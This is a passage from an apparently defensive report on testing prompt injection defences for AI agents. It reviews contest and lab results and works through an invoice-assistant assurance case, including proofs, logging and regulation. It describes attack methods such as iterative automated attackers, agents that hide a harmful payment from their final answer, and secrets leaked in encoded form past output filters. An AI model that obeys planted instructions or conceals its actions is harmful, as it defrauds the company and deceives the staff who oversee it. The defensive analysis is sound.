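The gap is also much smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found, though both teams tested PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign. In the tests on Qwen3-4B, adaptive attacks on these three succeeded at most 50% of the time. The two teams used different models and attack budgets, so attacks described as "adaptive" can differ in strength. A developer who reports that a safeguard survived adaptive attacks needs to say which attacks were used and how many attempts each was allowed.

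The same caution applies to RETA, the defence that He and colleagues trained to check each action against the user's request. The six adaptive methods succeeded against it 2.92% of the time on average on one model and 3.75% on the other. If each method again faced 40 cases, that is seven and nine successful attacks out of 240. RETA did much better than the older defences, but its own developers ran the test, and several of the twelve defences in the 2025 study also looked strong until somebody else attacked them.

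### Nine ways to keep a secret

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues measured how defences hold up over thousands of attempts. They put three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's system prompt and had a second model try to extract them. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the five best, rewrote them and added new approaches.

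A leak scored 0.30 for each secret, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each long phrase copied from the prompt. The researchers stopped once a defence's leak score reached 0.9, or after 500 rounds.

| Defence | Attacks before a leak of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| None | fewer than 250 |
| Screening the user's messages | about 390 |
| Rules such as "never reveal credentials" | about 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | about 840 |
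| Priority levels written into the prompt | about 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | about 2,770 |
| Filtering the chatbot's output | no leak in 5,000 |
| All of these combined | no leak in 5,000 |

The output filter is a short program that blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt. No attack got past it in any repeat of the test. Deep and colleagues report a total of 15,000 attacks, but the six runs of 5,000 they describe would add up to 30,000.

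The ninth configuration combined every defense except the output filter. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its highest score was 0.10 and a single complete secret would have scored 0.30, so it never revealed any of its three secrets in full. If any copied phrase counts as a failure, only the two configurations with an output filter had no failures.

The filter's perfect record is partly due to how the researchers measured leaks. Both the filter and the scoring program look for exact pieces of text. If the chatbot had spelled a secret out letter by letter or put it in a code, the filter would have let it through and the scorer would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. For the invoice assistant, a filter that searched emails to Halden for "€1,790" would miss "ten euros under eighteen hundred", which would still break R3.

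The experiment also covered attacks that users type into a chat, not ones that strangers hide in an agent's mail, and several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. Its most useful result for other testers is that a short test could have ended just before a breach. The attacker made almost no progress against the defences for many rounds, then succeeded almost completely in a single round. The defence with rules at both ends of the prompt had a worst score of 0.05 after 250 attacks and 0.95 after about 2,770.

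### A public competition

Gray Swan's three-week contest, which Dziemian and colleagues analysed, produced the largest set of human attacks on agents. The UK's AISI and several AI developers sponsored it, and 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking.

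A successful attack usually had to both make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In the invoice company example, the assistant would have to pay the thief and then tell the clerk only that it had paid Halden.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 (35%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |

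The second row omits four scenarios from a trial round. Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model by both measures, at 0.5% and 35%, but a buyer who saw only the first number would underestimate what patient attackers could do. Attacks kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports a similar contrast in an earlier contest on the same platform, with one policy violation for every 25 chats but an overall success rate of 100%.

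The success rate per attempt depends on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could try a text privately before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The rates are also lower because an attack counted as a success only if the assistant concealed the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and also hid it in roughly half of those. Actions that aren't concealed can still do harm, since a company that pays a thief loses the money even if the assistant mentions the payment.

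Dziemian and colleagues also tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. How well an attack transfers to another system can therefore depend on how resistant the first system was. One template, with only small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

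The contestants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. That is right about the attacker's knowledge, but a more skilled attacker could exceed these rates. The organisers plan to repeat the contest with new scenarios because the old attacks are already becoming less effective. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks from the contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

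### What developers report

Some developers now publish attack success rates for repeated attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces such rates from Gray Swan's benchmark. The probability that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 5.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the agent used a web browser.

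The numbers come from Anthropic's safety report on its own model, although an outside company designed the benchmark. OpenAI reports a figure that looks much better, with under 4% of GPT-Red's attacks succeeding against GPT-5.6. The attackers and the number of attempts differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a buyer can't compare them directly.

Other developers publish less. VentureBeat compared several companies' disclosures in early 2026 and found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2 had no equivalent to one outside test. In that test, jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at first and 78.5% of the time over several turns.

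### Two results that seem to disagree

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack had succeeded when Trajectory Labs tested Anthropic's newest models with the permission classifier on. In November, Kurakin and colleagues reported that even the most resistant model they tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed planted instructions in a third of scenarios. Both results can be true because the tests differed in almost every respect.

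| | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Attacker | texts tuned beforehand on Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 agents running on Argon, which revised their texts against the target |
| Attempts per scenario | 10 | up to 320 |
| Attacker's goal | irreversible harm, such as data theft or fraud | a harmless tool call unrelated to the task |
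| Defences outside the model | permission classifier and injection scanner | none |
| Result | 0 of 720 attempts succeeded | 87% of 100 scenarios held after 150 attempts, 66% after 320 |

Trajectory Labs kept its 72 scenarios secret from Anthropic. It had adapted its attacks to Opus 4.7, which was not in the results, and did not adapt them further to the models that were tested. Attacks that work on one resistant model often work on others, as happened in the public contest, so this is a harder test than an old benchmark. But it doesn't show how well Opus 5 would resist someone who spent a week rewriting the attack texts against it.

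Google's attackers did this with Argon. Eight teams of two agents shared notes and a ranking of the best texts so far, and each agent had 20 attempts. The agents could not read the target's private reasoning. They started with strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model.

The attacker's ability made a large difference. Argon held in at least 99% of scenarios after 150 attempts when weaker Gemini models attacked it, compared with 87% when it attacked itself. If Google had tested only the weaker attackers, it could have reported almost complete resistance. Kurakin and colleagues compared five attacking models and found that those better at hacking in general also tended to be better at this task. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests that an unchanged safeguard's score could fall as attackers get better models.

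Kurakin and colleagues gave their attacker harmless goals, so none of the 34 failures was a theft, and Argon might have refused some of the instructions if they had been harmful. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent called the tool the attacker intended with almost exactly the intended arguments, so the success rate is lower than it would be under a looser standard.

Google switched off every defence outside the model, so its study measured the model alone. Anthropic tested its models together with a classifier and recorded no successful attacks, but there were few attacks left for the classifier to stop. With no permission checks, attacks on the same Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which would be two of 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. The difference between two successes and none could easily be chance, so the test is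 good evidence that the models resist these attacks but almost no evidence about the classifier.

OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, had more room to show an effect. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, or about 137 and 42 out of 720, so Auto-review prevented roughly two thirds of the successes. Trajectory Labs connected both products to the web through the same in-house software, which made the comparison more even but left out the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

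Anthropic measured attack success per attempt, and Google measured it per scenario. Google's figures can be roughly converted to a per-attempt rate. If Argon's 66 successful defences each used up all 320 attempts, and every other run stopped at its first success, the attackers made between about 24,300 and 29,800 attempts to get 34 successes. That is 0.11% to 0.14% per attempt, close to the 0.09% for the Claude models without a classifier. The models, goals and attackers differed, so the similarity doesn't mean that Claude and Argon are equally resistant. But a per-attempt rate that looks like near-immunity can hide a serious weakness that shows up when success is measured per scenario and attackers have enough time.

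The other models in Google's study did far worse than Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the attacks in 34% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 10% at the full budget. The open models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted in only 1% at the full budget. A company that runs one of these open models would have to assume that a capable attacker can make it output almost any tool call. Neither study reported how many legitimate tasks the agents completed under attack, so a model that resisted by abandoning its work would have scored as well as one that resisted and finished it.

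### What zero successes can establish

A run of failures doesn't prove that the success rate is zero, because a small rate will often produce no successes by luck. The usual way to express the remaining doubt is a 95% upper bound, the highest success rate that would still have at least a 5% chance of producing no successes. If n attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

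p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. But the attempts came in groups of ten that shared a scenario. If the outcome depends entirely on the scenario, a model that resists once resists all ten times, so the test has only 72 independent results. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or about 4%.

The truth probably lies between these extremes, since models vary somewhat from run to run but some scenarios are clearly harder than others. If the invoice company received ten hostile emails a year, a success rate of 0.4% would give a 4% chance of at least one success that year, while a rate of 4% would give a 34% chance. By the same calculation, zero successes in 129 browser scenarios are compatible with a rate of up to 2.3% per scenario.

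More repetitions of the same 72 scenarios would do little to lower the cautious bound. Lowering it to 0.4% would take about 720 different scenarios. Testers with a limited budget can add scenarios to learn more about how safeguards hold up across different situations, or repeat existing ones to learn more about how they withstand a persistent attacker.

Both bounds also assume that the tested attacks and future attacks are random samples from the same collection, but an attacker who studies the target doesn't choose attacks at random. Argon had a nearly perfect record against Google's weaker attackers. The stronger attacker then succeeded in 34 scenarios, a result that no calculation based on the weaker attackers' failures could have predicted.

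### Proofs and attack tests

A proof shows that no input of a certain kind can lead to a forbidden result, if its assumptions hold. For the monitor that enforces R1, a proof can cover every possible account number, so an attacker gains nothing by rewriting an email 320 times. The proof assumes that every payment goes through the monitor and that the supplier register is correct.

An attack test runs the actual system, including any forgotten route to the bank, so it can reveal that one of those assumptions is false. But it covers only the attacks someone tried. Nasr and colleagues argue that an attack test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They contrast this with cryptography, where security means resisting every attacker with a stated amount of computing power.

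Nobody has a comparable proof covering all possible texts for trained models, detectors or permission classifiers, so attack tests are the main evidence. Their value depends on how hard the testers tried. For a monitor or a labelling system, attacking its assumptions is a better test than rewording emails. Testers can send hostile tool calls straight to the monitor, as if the attacker already controlled the model. Sapien evaluates its policies this way. Testers can also look for another way to reach the bank, leave the label off a tool, or request two payments at the same moment.

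The two methods also cover different kinds of failure. For example, CaMeL doesn't guarantee that an agent will compare quotes without bias, but testers can measure the bias, as the experiments with simulated shops did. The comparison by He and colleagues left out CaMeL because they thought it could be compared reliably only on tasks where both safety and usefulness depend on the untrusted text. Comparing quotes is such a task. The company could prove that an order never goes to an account outside its register, but it would need experiments to learn how easily a supplier can persuade the agent to give it the order.

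## Stating and supporting a claim of protection

A company that has a proof for one safeguard and attack tests for another can use an assurance argument to set out what they show about its assistant. The argument consists of a claim about how the system behaves, the assumptions the claim depends on, and the evidence that the claim holds if those assumptions are true.

A claim of protection is useful only if people can say what would refute it. "The invoice assistant is secure" is too vague for that. If a thief bribed a clerk to edit the supplier register and the assistant then paid the thief, the developer could say that the assistant had worked perfectly, and the company could disagree because it had lost money. A more useful claim is "no email can change the account the assistant pays, provided the supplier register is intact and every payment passes the monitor". Testers know what to try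 against this claim, and one payment to a stranger's account could refute it.

This version is still imprecise, because a forged invoice in Norvik's name might make the assistant pay Norvik instead of Halden, and in that sense an email would have changed the account. The company probably means that no email can make the assistant pay a supplier at any account other than the one on file for that supplier. It would then need a separate claim about forged invoices, such as "every payment matches an open purchase order."

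### Linking the evidence to the claim

Three statements together support the claim about accounts, and each needs its own evidence:

1. *The monitor refuses any payment call whose account differs from the one in the register.* The comparison is a short program, so a solver can search every possible account number for an exception.
2. *The bank accepts payments only from the monitor.* Testers can take over the assistant's computer and try to pay someone by every other route they find.
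3. *The assistant can't change the register.* The company can list everyone and everything with permission to edit it, then try to edit it from the assistant's own login.

If all three statements are true and the register was correct to begin with, the claim follows no matter which model the assistant uses or what the email contains. Proving the first statement does not establish the claim if the second is false.

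### A claim for the whole assistant

The table below extends this to all three rules and to fair choice among quotes. The example is invented, and a company would have to set its own pass marks, as those shown are not recommendations.

| Claim | Safeguard | Assumptions | Evidence | Pass mark | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: money goes only to the account on file | Monitor compares the account with the register | Register is correct; bank accepts only the monitor's key | Proof of the comparison; attack test of other routes to the bank | Solver finds no exception; no test payment gets through | A thief persuades the finance staff to change the register |
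| R2: a manager approves payments that take a supplier's daily total above €5,000 | Monitor adds up the day's payments, including pending ones | Only managers can create approvals; monitor counts every tool that moves money | Exhaustive check of 8,192 short sequences of payments | Every decision is correct | A manager approves a bad payment |
| R3: no supplier sees a rival's quote | Labels list who may read each item; software checks every outgoing message | Every quote has the right label; no message leaves unchecked | Attack test in 300 scenarios | No quote reaches a rival | A supplier infers a rival's price from a request for a discount |
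| Sales talk doesn't decide which quote wins | Assistant compares extracted fields; monitor caps the price at 3% above the cheapest suitable quote | Written criteria cover what the company values; quoted facts are true | Attack test with and without praise; sampled review of real orders | Praise changes the winner at most 5 percentage points more often than a plain rerun does; reviewer finds no unexplained choice | About €54 on an order like the one for paper, plus late or poor deliveries |

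The exhaustive check for R2 uses sequences of three payments. Each payment goes to one of two suppliers, with or without approval, and has one of four amounts: €0.01, €2,500, €5,000 or €5,000.01. Two payments of €2,500 reach the limit exactly, and one more cent exceeds it. There are 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 kinds of payment and 16³ = 4,096 sequences. Testers run each sequence twice, once with the payments made one after another and once with all three made at the same time, which makes 8,192 cases. The check is exhaustive only within this range, so a fault that appears only around midnight needs its own test.

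For R3, if no data leaked in 300 independent scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate would be about 1% per scenario, by the method used for other attack tests. That bound would apply only to attacks like those tested. The tests should include image links and other side effects of displaying a message, since EchoLeak got data out that way.

The test of fair choice needs a baseline because a model may pick a different winner when it receives the same quotes twice. Testers measure how often the winner changes when they rerun identical quotes and how often it changes when they add praise, then compare the two rates. With 500 runs of each kind, chance could easily shift the difference by two percentage points, so the company couldn't use this test to check a limit of one point.

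In the sampled review, a buyer repeats the decision for one order in four without knowing what the assistant chose. If the assistant orders paper once a week, the buyer reviews 13 orders a year. If praise had swayed 5% of all orders, the chance that the sample contained none would be 0.95¹³, or about 51%. Finding no swayed orders would therefore be weak evidence that manipulation is rare. The review may still reveal a problem that nobody thought to test, such as a criterion missing from the company's list.

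### Which changes void which evidence

All of this evidence concerns the assistant as it was on the day of the test.

| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence the company must renew |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Proof for R1; exhaustive check for R2 | Tests of fair choice; any attack test for R3 in which the old model could have refused |
| New tool | Proof that the monitor compares accounts correctly | Search for other routes to the bank; list of payment tools for R2; labels and outgoing channels for R3 |
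| Edited policy | Tests of routes to the bank and of the labels, if the edit leaves them alone | Proofs and checks for the edited rule and for any rule it can override |

Replacing the model affects fair choice most, because models vary so much in their susceptibility to sales talk. In the headphone experiments by Buecheler and colleagues, rewording one fact influenced GPT-4o's choices as much as a 22% difference in price, but had no effect on Llama's. For R3, the company can send forbidden messages straight to the software that checks the labels. The results stay valid when the model is replaced, because the test doesn't involve the model. A company that rents its model also has to treat an update by the provider as a new model, and should use a fixed version if the provider offers one.

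A new tool can make an assumption false without changing the code the company proved correct. For example, a tool that runs small programs to tidy spreadsheets might create another way to reach the bank's key or the register.

A policy edit can make the claim false. If the company lets a manager approve payments to an account that isn't on file, R1 as written is no longer true, and the old proof describes a program the company no longer uses. An edit can also change the effect of rules that nobody edited. In Progent, for example, a fixed rule that explicitly allows a call makes the system skip the policy for the current task.

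Attack tests also go out of date even when the company changes nothing, because attackers get better models. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, held up far better against older attacking models than against itself. The company should therefore date its attack tests and repeat them on a schedule. The proof for R1 doesn't go out of date in this way, although its assumptions may.

### What to log

When something goes wrong, the company needs records that show which part of its argument failed. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity. This could include everything the model reads and writes, along with its tool use. For each payment, the invoice company would want to keep:

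- the exact text the model received, the source of each part, and the model's output;
- the versions of the model, the tools and the policy;
- the monitor's decision, with the account and daily total it looked up;
- any approval, with the request as the manager saw it;
- the bank's reply.

Suppose Halden complains that €1,840 never arrived, and the bank's records show that the money went to an unfamiliar account. If the monitor has no entry for the payment, the payment bypassed the monitor and statement 2 was false. If the entry shows that the register contained the unfamiliar account, someone changed the register, and the company can look up who did. If the register contained a different account and the monitor allowed the payment anyway, either the program is faulty or the company was running a different version from the one it had proved correct.

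The saved input also helps explain why the model requested the payment. An investigator can run the model on that input fifty times with the suspicious email and fifty times without it. If the model outputs the wrong account in forty of the first fifty runs and none of the second fifty, the email almost certainly caused the error. Researchers need complete records too. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of agent security and list incomplete capture of an agent's state among the obstacles to comparing and reproducing results.

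The company should log refused calls too. David C notes that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls can reveal it early. Several refused payments to the same unknown account would be a good reason to read that day's mail.

These logs would contain every supplier's quotes, so the assistant would have another way to break R3 if it could search them. If it could edit them, it could also erase the evidence of a failure. The assistant should therefore have no access to the logs, and only the harness and the monitor should be able to write to them.

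### Legal and official requirements

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, covers robustness and cybersecurity in Article 15 for systems that it classes as high-risk, and in Article 55 for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". It sets no test and no maximum rate of successful attacks, and requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods of measurement.

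The article requires measures, where appropriate, against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It doesn't name prompt injection, but a hostile line in an email seems to fit that description. Tresk's boasting is a harder case, because the company invited Tresk to send a quote, and a lawyer could argue that praise exploits no "vulnerability". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55.

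Nobody has to comply with Article 15 of the EU AI Act yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Under the original schedule, every rule in the Act would have applied by 2 August 2027. The regulation attributes the changes partly to delays in the technical standards that would help companies show compliance.

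High-risk systems in use before those dates are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption gives some companies a reason to delay a redesign, even one that would make a system safer.

Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers, so Article 15 probably wouldn't bind the invoice company. It would bind the provider of an agent that ranks job applicants. David C uses such a system to illustrate prompt injection. In the example, a candidate hides an instruction in a CV telling the system to approve it for interview.

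In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on testing. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran initial experiments on agent hijacking, its term for a type of indirect prompt injection. NIST concluded that evaluators should keep improving their shared test frameworks and that tests need to be adaptive, but this advice is not binding. In January, NIST (2026) published a request for information, which sets no rules but asks companies and researchers how to measure and improve the security of agents.

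The NCSC's post is also voluntary advice, and it mainly describes how to manage risk. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but David C doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the risk from a language model. He warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and says a task may not suit a language model if the company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

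He advises designers to prioritize limits enforced by ordinary software over attempts to keep hostile text away from the model. He endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. While reading Halden's email, the invoice assistant could then do only what Halden may do, which doesn't include making payments. Payment would need a separate step that didn't take instructions from the email. The rule resembles Biba's low-water-mark policy and would cause the same inconvenience if the company applied it to the whole assistant.

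In August 2026, the security non-profit OWASP updated its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first for the third year running, but wouldn't have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few successful injections reach public databases because security teams work hard to stop them. That is plausible, but incident counts would also be low if attackers seldom tried or victims seldom noticed, and the counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

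"Excessive agency", which means giving an agent more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third on OWASP's list. OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go. These are design recommendations within a process for setting priorities, and they are not binding unless a customer writes them into a contract. OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents in December, with "Agent Goal Hijack" as its first entry. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, which is meant to extend its guidance to controls that operate while an agent is running.

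### Does assurance reward paperwork?

Critics can object that a company may produce all the right documents without protecting anyone. For example, *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. The provider would answer "yes" whether nine out of ten attacks in those tests succeeded or none did.

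A thorough list of threats can also be mistaken for evidence of protection. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Narajala and Narayan (2025) describe nine threats to agents and propose a framework of countermeasures. Seven security and AI specialists reviewed the threats, but Narajala and Narayan state that their work is mainly theoretical and doesn't rest on extensive attacks against live systems. A company could use such a list to find assumptions it had overlooked, but not to show that its monitor works.

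The best reply to the objection is that people can attack an assumption once someone has written it down. A tester who reads the row for R1 knows to look for a second copy of the bank's key, or to phone the finance department and pretend to be Halden. The tester could not derive a specific test from a statement that the assistant "follows industry best practice".

This reply works only if somebody capable makes the attempt. A company that sets its own pass marks and chooses its own testers has an incentive to set low marks and pick lenient testers. It can reduce the temptation by fixing the pass marks before testing and letting outsiders choose the attacks. Published research won't fill every gap either. Baek and colleagues examined 22 studies that had released their code, data or attack texts, and most of the evidence concerned attacks on single agents through prompts, memory and tools.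 Attacks that exploit the relationship between people and agents received less attention, even though R2 depends on a manager who can recognise a bad request.

Writing the assumptions down can help attackers as well as testers. Nasr and colleagues broke MELON more often when their attack used knowledge of its design, so a company that relies on such a defence may prefer to show the details only to its testers. Publishing the rule behind R1 is much less risky, because knowing that the monitor compares two account numbers doesn't help a thief make them match. But if the document names the employees who can edit the register, a thief would know whom to target.
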